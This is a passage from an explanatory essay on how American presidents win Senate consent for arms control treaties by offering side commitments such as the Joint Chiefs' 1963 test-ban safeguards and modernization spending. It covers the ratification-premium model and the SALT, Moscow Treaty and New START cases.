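# Safeguards and modernization pledges as the price of Senate consent to arms treaties

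## How the Senate consents to treaties and where side commitments come in

An American president can negotiate and sign an arms treaty, but cannot ratify it, and so bind the United States to it, until two thirds of the Senate consent. Presidents short of votes have often won them by promising more weapons work, more money or more military readiness in areas the treaty does not restrict. Such a domestic promise, to do something the treaty itself does not require, is a side commitment. The best-known examples are the safeguards, lists of unilateral measures that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, first attached to a nuclear test ban in 1963. Treaties that passed this way restrained some weapons while the United States put more effort into others, so anyone judging one of these treaties has to consider its side commitments too.

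### The two-thirds rule

Under Article II of the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, 67 must be in favour, so 34 can block a treaty. Absences lower the threshold slightly. On New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, 97 senators voted, so 65 votes would have been enough. The Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00298* records 71 in favour and 26 against, so the treaty would have failed if seven supporters had voted against it.

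A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so the Treaty of Versailles failed in March 1920 even though it won 49 votes to 35. The most important vote therefore belongs to the pivotal senator, who completes the two-thirds majority and usually sits with the opposition. According to *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz of how presidents win these votes, Obama needed at least nine Republicans for New START.

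After signature, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee holds hearings, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees usually review arms treaties as well. Foreign Relations can then report the treaty to the full Senate or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty remains pending when a Congress ends. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground nuclear tests, was signed in 1974, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1990.

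The full Senate's final vote is on a resolution of ratification, the text by which it gives its consent. Even if the Senate consents, the president may still decline to ratify the treaty. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, stresses this in the U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*. He also reasons that because the Senate may refuse consent for any reason, it may attach conditions to it.

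The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) sorts the Senate's conditions by their effect. An amendment changes the treaty's text and a reservation changes what the United States owes under it, so either one needs the other country's agreement. Understandings clarify the text, declarations state the Senate's opinion, and provisos deal with American law and procedure. The Senate needs only a simple majority to add any of these. But administrations nearly always resist changes that would reopen the negotiation, and the Senate usually votes such changes down.

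Side commitments exist largely because a sceptical senator has little chance of rewriting a treaty that two governments have already signed, but a fair chance of getting something at home, where the president can agree without going back to Moscow. New START shows how many provisions can accumulate before a vote. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it on 8 April 2010, and it reached the Senate on 13 May. By 1 October, when the committee sent the treaty to the floor, its proposed resolution contained 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010). The Senate voted on 22 December.

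### Treaties and executive agreements

A two-thirds vote is hard to win, and presidents can avoid it by making executive agreements. Under international law, any agreement that states intend to be legally binding is a treaty. In American law, the word covers only agreements submitted to the Senate for two-thirds consent, and the rest are executive agreements. Some of these rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Others, called congressional-executive agreements, rest on an ordinary act of Congress, which needs only a majority in each house.

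Most arms control agreements have gone through the harder process of treaty approval. A 1961 law barred the government from committing the country to reduce its armaments except by treaty or with further legislation, and the Senate has since insisted on treaties in most cases. Richard Nixon used legislation in 1972 for the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year limit on building new launchers for long-range missiles. A president can also act without any binding text. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced, without consulting or notifying the Senate beforehand, that he was taking short-range nuclear weapons off navy ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps within days.

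Rynearson recalls that a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee defended the Senate's role by threatening to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement. Congress has also increased its oversight of alternatives to treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that since 2022 the secretary of state has had to send Congress the texts of certain non-binding instruments as well as binding ones.

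The form of an agreement determines whose votes a president needs, and so who can ask for something in return. A president would face the same choice of form with an AI restraint deal, meaning an agreement between states to limit or halt the development of more capable AI systems.

### What the nuclear treaties limit

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device, and a delivery system carries it to the target. The long-range delivery systems are land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. In a nuclear test, engineers set off a device to learn whether a design works or what its effects would be. They measure the explosion's power in kilotons, and one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

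The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Later agreements capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the 1996 treaty, but the United States has not conducted a nuclear test since September 1992.

Other treaties limit the number of weapons. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not. Warheads in storage did not count toward the warhead limit, and each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

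Each of these limits leaves much unrestricted. Both sides can still build more warheads under a test ban and better weapons under a ceiling on numbers. New START expressly permitted modernization, which means replacing or refurbishing warheads, the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, and the plants and laboratories that support them. Most of the side commitments presidents have made involve activities that the treaties don't restrict.

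### Side commitments and verification

Parties to a treaty use verification to check that the others comply. New START provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, regular exchanges of data, and a unique identifier for every missile and bomber, so that inspectors could match each one to the declared list. Obama also made a side commitment when he sent the treaty to the Senate, promising $80 billion for nuclear modernization.

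Russia had to agree to the inspections, and the United States had to accept Russian inspectors in return. The $80 billion for American weapons required neither. Inspections raise the chance of catching a violation. Such spending doesn't change that chance, but it reduces what the United States stands to lose if the other side cheats, relations sour, or an American warhead type turns out to be faulty. A senator who distrusts Moscow might reasonably want either or both.

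Side commitments and verification can overlap. One of the 1963 safeguards was a promise to improve American equipment for detecting Soviet tests. It was a side commitment because the treaty did not require it, but it also served verification. The word "safeguards" can also mislead, because the International Atomic Energy Agency uses it for its own inspections of nuclear material, which are verification in the ordinary sense.

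The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, written in 2009 when Obama hoped to revive that treaty, says that debate often changes no votes, because each side repeats its case and rebuts the other's, while bargaining often does change them. Safeguards give undecided senators something to bargain over. The claim that bargaining changes votes is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measurement, and should be treated with some caution because the Senate rejected the same treaty in 1999 despite the safeguards offered with it.

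### Whose word senators take

Few senators can judge for themselves whether 1,550 warheads are enough. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter during the debate over SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range weapons, "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head." Voters offer little guidance. In a Pew survey shortly before the New START vote, most Americans favoured the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. So senators look for someone who knows the subject and whose motives they trust.

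The Joint Chiefs' opinion of a treaty carries particular weight because they would have to fight with whatever forces it left them. A hesitant senator can cite their support to critics at home, and opponents can use their objections as the strongest testimony against the treaty. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the Chiefs' backing is necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. Senators may doubt their endorsement because presidents appoint the Chiefs and can often pick officers who share their views. In 1999 their chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that the Chiefs supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty with its package of safeguards, but only 48 senators voted for it.

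The weapons laboratories have a similar authority on testing. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of the weapon. If a treaty bans test explosions, confidence that an ageing warhead still works has to rest on the judgement of the scientists who maintain it, which hardly anyone outside the laboratories can check. A laboratory director's doubts can therefore hurt a test ban's chances in the Senate, much as a general's doubts can hurt those of a treaty limiting missiles.

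These witnesses all had real expertise, but they also stood to gain from what they asked for. In their 1963 list, the Chiefs asked for modern laboratories and a vigorous programme of underground tests. During the SALT II debate, an unnamed Pentagon official wrote that the Chiefs were using the treaty as a "tacit lever" to strengthen American defences.

### The record of votes

The table lists the main arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, some of which have many other members. It follows Kreps and colleagues, except for several entries corrected from official records.

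| Agreement | What it limits | Signed | President's party at signing | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | All but underground tests | 1963 | Democrat | 80–19 (1963) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | 1968 | Democrat | 83–15 (1969)* |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Defences against missiles | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 (1972) |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | New missile launchers | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 (1972), by legislation |
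| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | 1974 | Republican | 98–0 (1990) |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | 1979 | Democrat | No vote |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 1987 | Republican | 93–5 (1988) |
| Conventional Forces in Europe | Non-nuclear arms in Europe | 1990 | Republican | 90–4 (1991) |
| START I | Long-range warheads and delivery systems | 1991 | Republican | 93–6 (1992) |
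| START II | The same, at lower levels | 1993 | Republican | 87–4 (1996)* |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | 1996 | Democrat | 48–51 (1999) |
| Moscow Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | 2002 | Republican | 95–0 (2003) |
| New START | Long-range warheads and delivery systems | 2010 | Democrat | 71–26 (2010) |

*The other party held the presidency when the Senate voted.*

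The published table dates the START I vote to 1994, under a Democratic president, but the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) dates it to October 1992, when Bush was still in office. For the Moscow Treaty, the article gives 94–0 in one place and 95–0 in another, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) confirms 95–0, in March 2003. New START dates from 2010, not 2009. Two discrepancies remain between the table and the 2001 study by the Congressional Research Service. The table has 83–15 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the study has 81–15. For the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the table has 88–2 and the study has 83–17. The study's 83–17 is probably a slip, since it gives the same count for the Seabed Arms Control Treaty, the entry just before it.

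In the table, no agreement signed by a Republican president drew more than six votes against. Every agreement signed by a Democrat that reached a vote drew at least 15, and one failed. Jimmy Carter gave up on SALT II before a vote. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Outer Space Treaty, which passed 88–0 under Lyndon Johnson. The treaties also differ in how much they require, since a ban on every nuclear explosion is a bigger step than the Moscow Treaty was. Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between the parties in how often their treaties win ratification. They argue that Democrats make more concessions to win it, and they call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

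The last two rows also give little reason to think that better verification is what wins over a sceptical Senate. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. It relied on those of START I, which were due to lapse in 2009, three years before the new limits took effect, yet no senator voted against the treaty. New START had a full inspection system, and 26 senators voted against it. The comparison is rough, because relations with Russia were warmer in 2003 and START I inspections were still under way.

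A president who is short of votes has to assemble a package of promises, and first needs an endorser, a senator with defence expertise whose support tells less informed colleagues that the treaty is safe. The promises are then drafted, usually with the endorser and the Chiefs watching, and checked against the treaty to make sure it allows them. An offer of more underground tests helped in 1963, for example, but would be useless under a ban on all tests. The promises also need funding, which requires the House as well as the Senate, and a legal form that will hold after the president who made them has left office. It is best to weigh the promises against the treaty's benefits before the package is complete, because a president who wants the treaty badly enough may agree to more new weapons work than the treaty is worth.

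## Choosing whose support to buy, and why a bought endorsement still persuades

To win the votes they still needed, Jimmy Carter with SALT II and Barack Obama with New START each bargained mostly with one senator whose judgement on defence the others trusted, rather than asking each undecided senator what they wanted. Kreps and colleagues use a formal model to explain how that senator's endorsement can still persuade the others, who have reason to doubt it if they know the endorser won a bigger defence budget by backing the treaty. The model also gives a president some guidance on whom to approach.

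### What each player wants and knows

The model has three American players: the president, the pivotal senator and the endorser. All three judge a level of military effort by the same formula:

U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

m_D is the share of American resources that goes to the military, and m_F is the same share for the adversary. The first part of the formula is what remains for everything else. The second part is the American share of whatever the two countries compete over, such as territory or influence, which depends on how their military efforts compare. g is the weight a player puts on that contest. A hawk has a high g and a dove a low one, so they can agree on every fact about Soviet missiles and still disagree about a treaty.

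A treaty lowers both m_D and m_F if the adversary complies. If the adversary cheats, only American effort falls. Kreps and colleagues allow cheating to be read broadly, to include any later action by the adversary that makes the American cuts unsafe. They assume that the president and the endorser know which outcome to expect, while the pivotal senator has only a rough probability.

A president who submits a treaty is hurt politically if the Senate rejects it, and a senator from the other party gains something by rejecting it.

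### Why a dove's signature proves little

A president who is dovish enough will sign a treaty even when he knows that the adversary will break it, because the treaty gives him cover for weapons cuts he already wanted to make. The pivotal senator therefore learns nothing from his signature about whether the treaty is safe. A more hawkish president would refuse a treaty he expected the adversary to break, so his signature is evidence that it is safe. This is how Kreps and colleagues explain the old saying that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could go to China. They think Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone too, but would have had to concede more to win support.

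An endorser can signal to the pivotal senator whether a treaty is safe, and will do so without getting anything in return if she is no more hawkish than the senator. She backs the treaty when it is safe and stays silent when it isn't, and the senator follows her. But senators who specialize in defence tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they will oppose some treaties that the pivotal senator would welcome. When such an endorser stays silent, the senator can't tell whether the treaty is dangerous or just too dovish for her. The senator can't simply vote yes either, because a dovish president who could count on that vote would submit unsafe treaties as well. In the model, the senator has to reject some unendorsed treaties to deter the president from doing this.

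Without side commitments, a dovish president can either shrink the American cuts until the hawkish endorser supports them without getting anything in return, or keep the deeper cuts and risk defeat. Offering the endorser a side commitment gives him a third option.

### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, both countries start with a military effort of 0.2, meaning that each devotes a fifth of its resources to its military. The treaty would reduce the adversary's effort to 0.1 and that of the United States to 0.05, and the adversary will sign on no other terms.

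Without a treaty the two efforts are equal, so the United States secures half of the contested good. If the adversary complies, American effort is 0.05 out of a combined 0.15, which secures a third. If the adversary cheats, it is 0.05 out of 0.25, which secures a fifth. For an endorser with a g of 1.2, having no treaty is worth 0.8 + 1.2 × 1/2 = 1.4. A treaty that the adversary honours is worth 0.95 + 1.2 × 1/3 = 1.35, and one that it breaks is worth 0.95 + 1.2 × 1/5 = 1.19. The same sums for the other players give this table:

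| Player | g | No treaty | Adversary complies | Adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.083 | 1.030 |
| Pivotal senator | 0.8 | 1.200 | 1.217 | 1.110 |
| Endorser | 1.2 | 1.400 | 1.350 | 1.190 |

The president gains about 0.083 if the adversary complies and 0.03 if it cheats, so he would sign either way. The pivotal senator gains about 0.017 if the adversary complies but loses 0.09 if it cheats, so she should vote yes only if she is at least 84 percent sure that it will comply.

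The endorser loses in both cases, and she needs at least 0.05 to make up for a safe treaty and at least 0.21 to make up for an unsafe one. A president with a safe treaty gains 0.083, so he can give her 0.05 and still be better off. A president with an unsafe treaty gains only 0.03, so giving her 0.21 would leave him worse off. The deal therefore happens only when the treaty is safe, and a senator who sees it happen can stop worrying about the adversary.

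Some presidents don't need to buy an endorsement because their own signature is believable evidence that the treaty is safe. A president with a g of 0.8, the same as the pivotal senator's, would lose 0.09 if the adversary cheated, so he would never sign an unsafe version. For this treaty, the signature of any president with a g between 0.5 and 0.9 is believable. A president below 0.5 would sign even if he expected cheating, and one above 0.9 wouldn't want the treaty at all.

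This example shows only how the prices work. In the appendix to their article, Kreps and colleagues require each player's g to be more than four times the adversary's effort, which rules out players who would want to spend more on arms when the adversary spends less. The adversary's effort here is 0.2, so each g would have to exceed 0.8, and only the endorser's does.

### What the price tells other senators

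In the model, the pivotal senator considers the size of the payment as well as the endorsement. The endorser is always worse off when the adversary keeps its forces, so she demands a larger payment to back an unsafe treaty than a safe one. A payment between those two amounts, from 0.05 to just under 0.21 in the illustration, would win her over only if the treaty were safe. An endorsement bought within that range therefore indicates a safe treaty. If the president has had to pay more, the senator should vote no, because the endorser would demand that much only for an unsafe treaty.

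A president who wants an endorsement to persuade other senators therefore has to make the concessions behind it public, since they can't draw conclusions from terms they don't know. The endorser needs a settled reputation as a hawk, because colleagues have to be sure she would have refused a modest offer to support a dangerous treaty. She also has to know something they don't, because otherwise the president can gain her vote but her colleagues learn nothing from it.

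Kreps and colleagues reason that a president might not pay the pivotal senator directly because she is busy and gets a treaty more to her liking if a tougher colleague does the bargaining. Paying an endorser instead may also save the president something. To convince an uninformed senator by payment alone, a president with a safe treaty has to offer more than a president with an unsafe one would be willing to match, whereas the endorser already knows the treaty is safe and only wants compensation. How much the president saves depends on the numbers, and in the illustration he saves nothing. An unsafe treaty is worth only 0.03 to a president there, so a payment of just over 0.03 would convince the pivotal senator, while the endorser requires 0.05. But the senator would have to know fairly exactly what an unsafe treaty was worth to the president, which is a lot to expect of someone who lacks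 information.

The model does not specify what the president offers in return for an endorsement, but in practice he usually offers defence measures. An endorser who backed a treaty in return for a dam in her home state could hardly tell colleagues that she had judged it on national security grounds. More military effort in an area the treaty does not restrict looks better, and it also meets her actual objection by making the total American reduction smaller.

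The appendix also derives the president's best package, which contains the cuts that someone exactly halfway between him and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. A more dovish president proposes deeper cuts and offers more to get them through. Sometimes the endorser is so hawkish, or so partisan, that the president does better to offer nothing and take his chances on the vote.

### SALT I: concessions that cost Nixon little

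Kreps and colleagues test the model on two pairs of treaties. In each pair, a Republican president negotiated one treaty and a Democratic president negotiated the other, both on long-range nuclear weapons and in the same era. The earlier pair is SALT I and SALT II.

Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the five-year freeze on new launchers in 1972. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, which critics emphasized. Still, as early as January 1972 the White House was hearing that no more than 20 senators would be opposed, and in the end two were. Nixon had to bargain harder within his own government. In a transcript published by the State Department, Secretary of State William Rogers tells him that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, would not support ratification without the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. Miller (1984), in *Politics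 over Promise*, a study of how domestic politics obstructs arms control, describes a broad modernization programme as the "fairly explicit condition" on which Laird and the Joint Chiefs backed the treaty.

Nixon agreed and gave up little by doing so. He had asked Congress for extra Trident money before the negotiators finished, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. Kissinger's memoir is weak evidence of what Nixon would have done otherwise, but the earlier budget request supports his account.

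The other person to satisfy was Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat from Washington state who had also helped win Senate approval of the 1963 test ban. Jackson wanted the next treaty to give both sides equal numbers. According to a press account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration gave no sign of agreeing with him until the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the SALT agreements without reservations. The White House then backed his amendment. So Jackson accepted a promise about a future treaty that a later president would have to negotiate.

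The model leaves out concessions that a president makes before signing a treaty, and so does any count of promises made during ratification. SALT I didn't limit multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets, and according to a Defense Department history, it didn't restrict the modernization of existing weapons either. According to Miller, Nixon and Kissinger didn't pursue a ban on multiple warheads partly because Laird and the Chiefs strongly opposed it and would have wanted too much in return for accepting it. By keeping the treaty narrow, Nixon had in effect made some of his concessions before he signed.

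### SALT II: Nunn's demand and Carter's answer

Carter had a much weaker reputation on defence. His inaugural address named the elimination of all nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, and he cancelled the B-1 that Nixon had promised. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, then handling congressional relations for the National Security Council, calculated that he needed to win 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

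Carter's staff tried two hawks before they found one who would bargain. To please Jackson, they had put his protégé, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team, but Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing summit and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, had helped Carter over the Panama Canal, but he was planning to run for president in 1980. A White House memo predicted that Baker would try to find a way to support the treaty while demanding huge, public concessions from the administration. He came out against it in June 1979. In the model's terms, he had too much to gain from the president's defeat.

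That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, who had the necessary standing. Ernest Hollings of South Carolina told colleagues, in the Congressional Record (1979), that no member of Congress was better informed on defence. Hollings was arguing for his own amendment to raise defence spending, which had Nunn's support, so he had reason to be generous. But White House aides also thought that other senators would follow Nunn. In July 1979 Nunn announced that he could support SALT II if defence spending grew much faster. He and two colleagues then wrote to Carter asking for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested.

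Like Nunn, Kissinger set conditions for his support. He was out of office by then, and his conditions included more weapons, according to *Kissinger* (1979), an early August report in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

Carter at first refused. In a September memorandum, Defence Secretary Brown and Budget Director McIntyre advised him to stay at 3 percent. They thought Nunn had some flexibility on the numbers, the Joint Chiefs could probably be persuaded to accept that level, and keeping to an existing pledge would help the White House resist matching claims for domestic programmes. A few days later, Nunn told the Senate that even 5 percent would not be enough, though it would allow great progress.

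Raising the figure could also lose votes. Three senators had already written to Carter in March asking him not to build up weapons that the treaty did not limit. A 1979 press report in the CIA's files describes another letter, in which 12 senators said they were "gravely concerned" at attempts to tie arms purchases to arms control. A president who needs 67 votes has to account for supporters who might defect if the figure rises, but the model, which has only one pivotal senator, leaves them out.

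Carter conceded part of the increase in October and the rest on 12 December. Kreps and colleagues put the result at around 4 percent, though the exact figure depends on the measure. In *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council*, Carter (1979) promised that funding would grow by an average of more than 4.5 percent a year over five years, and by more than 5 percent in the first year. Actual spending in that first year was to grow by more than 3 percent. In the same speech, he called a strong defence and SALT II both matters of common sense.

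Some of this increase in defence spending was surely a concession to win Senate support for the treaty, but it is hard to say how much. Time's *Nation* reported that week that Carter's main motive was keeping up with the Soviet Union, and Carter cited the hostage crisis in Iran. However, Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, had observed in September that there was no such surge of interest in defence spending until the SALT hearings began. Carter later said that Nunn had legitimately used the treaty to get more defence money from him.

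Nunn wanted more, and five days after the speech he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's slipping military position. In his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter thanked them for commending his five-year defence programme. In late December, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January Carter asked the Senate to delay the treaty, and The American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980) gives the invasion as his reason. In the model, an event like this makes the pivotal senator less willing to believe that the cuts are safe and moves the endorser towards her higher price. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the premium rose until Carter could no longer pay it.

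They also argue that he had come close, but the evidence is mixed. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate, believes the Senate would have ratified the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August. Nunn had declined to back a hostile report from the Armed Services Committee, and people thought he was leaning towards yes. But Rowny, who opposed the treaty, puts its support at about 55 votes in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*. Another opponent, writing in The Christian Science Monitor's *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, also thought it lacked the votes before the invasion. According to a January 1980 press report, again in the CIA's files, officials and senators disagreed about whether the treaty had already been moribund. SALT II therefore shows how a dovish president came to make concessions for an endorsement, but we can only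 guess whether they would have worked, since the Senate never voted.

### The Moscow Treaty: almost nothing to pay

The later pair is George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. Bush's negotiators needed only about five months. The treaty called for each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years but didn't require either to destroy any.

The complaints this time came from doves. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the treaty as flimsy as any the Senate had ever considered and pressed for stronger verification. The administration conceded almost nothing. It replied that the inspections under START I were enough, that keeping the dismantled weapons gave the United States useful flexibility, and that it had already committed $1 billion to help secure Russia's. Joe Biden, another Democrat, joined the Republican Richard Lugar in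 supporting a clean text, and the Senate rejected Kerry's proposal by 50 votes to 45. Kerry had no leverage, because senators who favour arms control would take a weak treaty over no treaty. A president has to take a hawk's demands seriously, because a hawk is more believable when he says he prefers no treaty.

New START had broadly similar terms, yet Obama had to offer heavy spending on modernization, first to Jon Kyl and then, when Kyl dropped out, to Bob Corker. The contrast fits the model well, but other differences between the cases could also help explain it. Obama asked for votes two years after Russia had invaded Georgia, and his treaty's new inspection system gave senators more to scrutinize.

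### How far the evidence goes

Four cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but they are too few to show how often it operates. In both pairs the Democrat also faced the worse relationship with Moscow, so Russian behaviour, rather than the president's dovishness, could explain why Senate consent required larger concessions. Kreps and colleagues partly answer this for SALT II by arguing that the treaty can't have been doomed under every president, because Gerald Ford, a Republican, had nearly finished a version of it before Carter took over. But being a Republican didn't protect Ford from the hawks. Miller recalls that Ford put those negotiations on hold in 1976 while Ronald Reagan was challenging him from the right for the Republican nomination.

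The treatment of the Joint Chiefs also affects the comparison. Kreps and colleagues leave them out of the model and count as a premium only what a president concedes beyond what the Chiefs require. Nixon's largest concessions went to the Chiefs and Laird, so they hardly count, whereas Carter's count because they went to a senator. The argument for discounting Nixon's concessions, that he wanted the weapons anyway, is sound, but by the end of 1979 Carter also had his own reasons to raise defence spending. The gap between the two men is probably real, but probably smaller than the paired cases suggest.

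Nunn fits this account awkwardly. Kreps and colleagues place politicians on a left-right scale computed from their votes in Congress, which puts him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. An endorser in that position should back a safe treaty without asking for anything in return. Most likely, a general left-right scale is a poor measure of views on defence, where Nunn was plainly a hawk. If so, the scale is also a doubtful guide to everyone else's position.

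In the model, the endorser has private knowledge about whether the adversary will comply. Nunn did raise concerns about verification, but he mainly argued that American forces were too weak, with or without the treaty. Colleagues would have learned from his endorsement that the treaty and budget together left the country strong enough, which is useful information but not quite the signal in the formal proof.

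In the model, the adversary asks for a fixed cut and then accepts whatever the president promises at home. A real adversary might see the new American weapons coming and decide that its own cuts were no longer safe. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered, so the assumption matters little in these cases, but it may not hold in others. A president might also point to his hawkish Senate to demand better terms from the adversary, and so have to promise less at home. That helps only up to a point, because an endorser who got her way in the negotiations can still ask for more after the signing.

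### Polarization and the price

As the parties move apart, a Democratic president must make larger extra concessions to win consent, because the pivotal senator and the endorser become more hawkish relative to the president and senators of the other party gain more from handing him a defeat. Kreps and colleagues show that hawkishness and partisanship are interchangeable in their model, since for any partisan senator there is a more hawkish one without partisan motives who would behave identically.

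In the illustration, suppose that defeating the president is worth 0.02 to the endorser. Her demand for endorsing a safe treaty then rises from 0.05 to 0.07, which the president can still meet because the treaty is worth 0.083 to him. An endorser with no partisan motive and a g of 1.32 instead of 1.2 would also ask for 0.07, and the president, who sees only the demand, can't tell which kind he is facing. If defeating him is worth 0.04 to her, she asks for 0.09, which is more than the treaty is worth to him. The treaty then fails, although it is safe and the pivotal senator would have liked it.

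Polarization also changes who counts as a dove. Some presidents whose signatures the Senate would once have trusted are now far enough from the pivotal senator to need an endorser, and they can win consent only for smaller arms cuts. The voting record roughly fits this. Among Republicans who voted, 76 percent supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and 80 percent supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Only 7 percent supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and 32 percent supported New START in 2010, after Obama had made large concessions. Democratic presidents had signed all four treaties, but the terms differed, so we can't attribute the fall to polarization alone.

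In a polarized Senate, a dovish president may end up with a larger total military effort than a more moderate one, even though his treaty makes deeper cuts. Voters tend to notice the treaty but miss the spending that won Senate consent, so he keeps his reputation as a dove and the next hawk he approaches is no easier to persuade. Kreps and colleagues expect some Democratic presidents to find the extra concessions required of them too great and use executive agreements instead.

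## Drafting the promises: the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Kennedy's administration took under seven weeks to draft the promises meant to win Senate support for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, from the end of the Moscow talks on 25 July 1963 to the president's letter to Senate leaders on 10 September. Later presidents reworded and reused the four safeguards at the centre of that package. The originals are now old enough that we can follow each one to its end.

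### What the Joint Chiefs feared

In an earlier memorandum to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed any treaty that banned American tests smaller than the United States could detect. They argued that the Soviet Union could cheat below that size and develop important new weapons. The negotiators in Moscow could not agree on how to monitor underground tests, so they settled for a treaty that left these tests legal. This removed much of the Chiefs' objection before anyone had drafted a safeguard.

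Two days after the negotiators initialled the treaty, General Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the secretary of state whether it had any military advantages or whether its supporters would have to rely on other grounds (Taylor, 1963, *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*). He also asked why Moscow was accepting a kind of ban it had rejected since 1959, and whether the United States could prove Soviet cheating to the world without revealing its detection methods.

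By mid-August the Chiefs had decided to support the treaty. They told the Senate that its military disadvantages were real but acceptable, according to FAS's *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured the treaty. The Congressional Research Service describes their remaining worry as "euphoria", a public mood in which the country would let down its guard. They made their support conditional on four safeguards, later lettered A to D:

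- **A.** A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, to improve American weapons in every area of military importance.
- **B.** Modern nuclear laboratories, with research programmes that would attract scientists and keep them.
- **C.** The facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty.
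- **D.** Better monitoring, within "feasible and practical limits", to detect violations and keep track of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Safeguard C came from recent experience. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing in 1958, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly started again, with 45 tests in two months. According to a history exhibit from Sandia, the weapons laboratory, the United States was not ready to resume atmospheric tests, and its first Pacific series did not begin until April 1962. Edward Teller, the physicist who was the treaty's best-known opponent, told senators that Moscow could abrogate the treaty in a day and carry out hundreds of explosions in a week, while the United States would be lucky to manage meaningful tests within three months.

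Teller also thought the Soviet tests of 1961 and 1962 might have given Moscow a decisive lead, and that a ban would stop American designers from closing it. Safeguard A let them keep testing underground. Safeguard B addressed the risk that good scientists would leave a field with fewer experiments. Safeguard D addressed secret Soviet testing, which even Taylor, who supported the treaty, predicted, according to TIME's *Defense*.

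### Senators ask for detail

FAS reports that almost no one at the hearings questioned the need for the safeguards, although some scientists doubted that the ban called for a large increase in safeguard activities. Senators with military expertise wanted to know what the administration would actually do. They included Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Henry Jackson, who sat on that committee and on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

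On 23 August, Taylor sent Russell criteria for judging whether the government's plans were adequate. The same day, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, sent a public letter with a top-secret annex.

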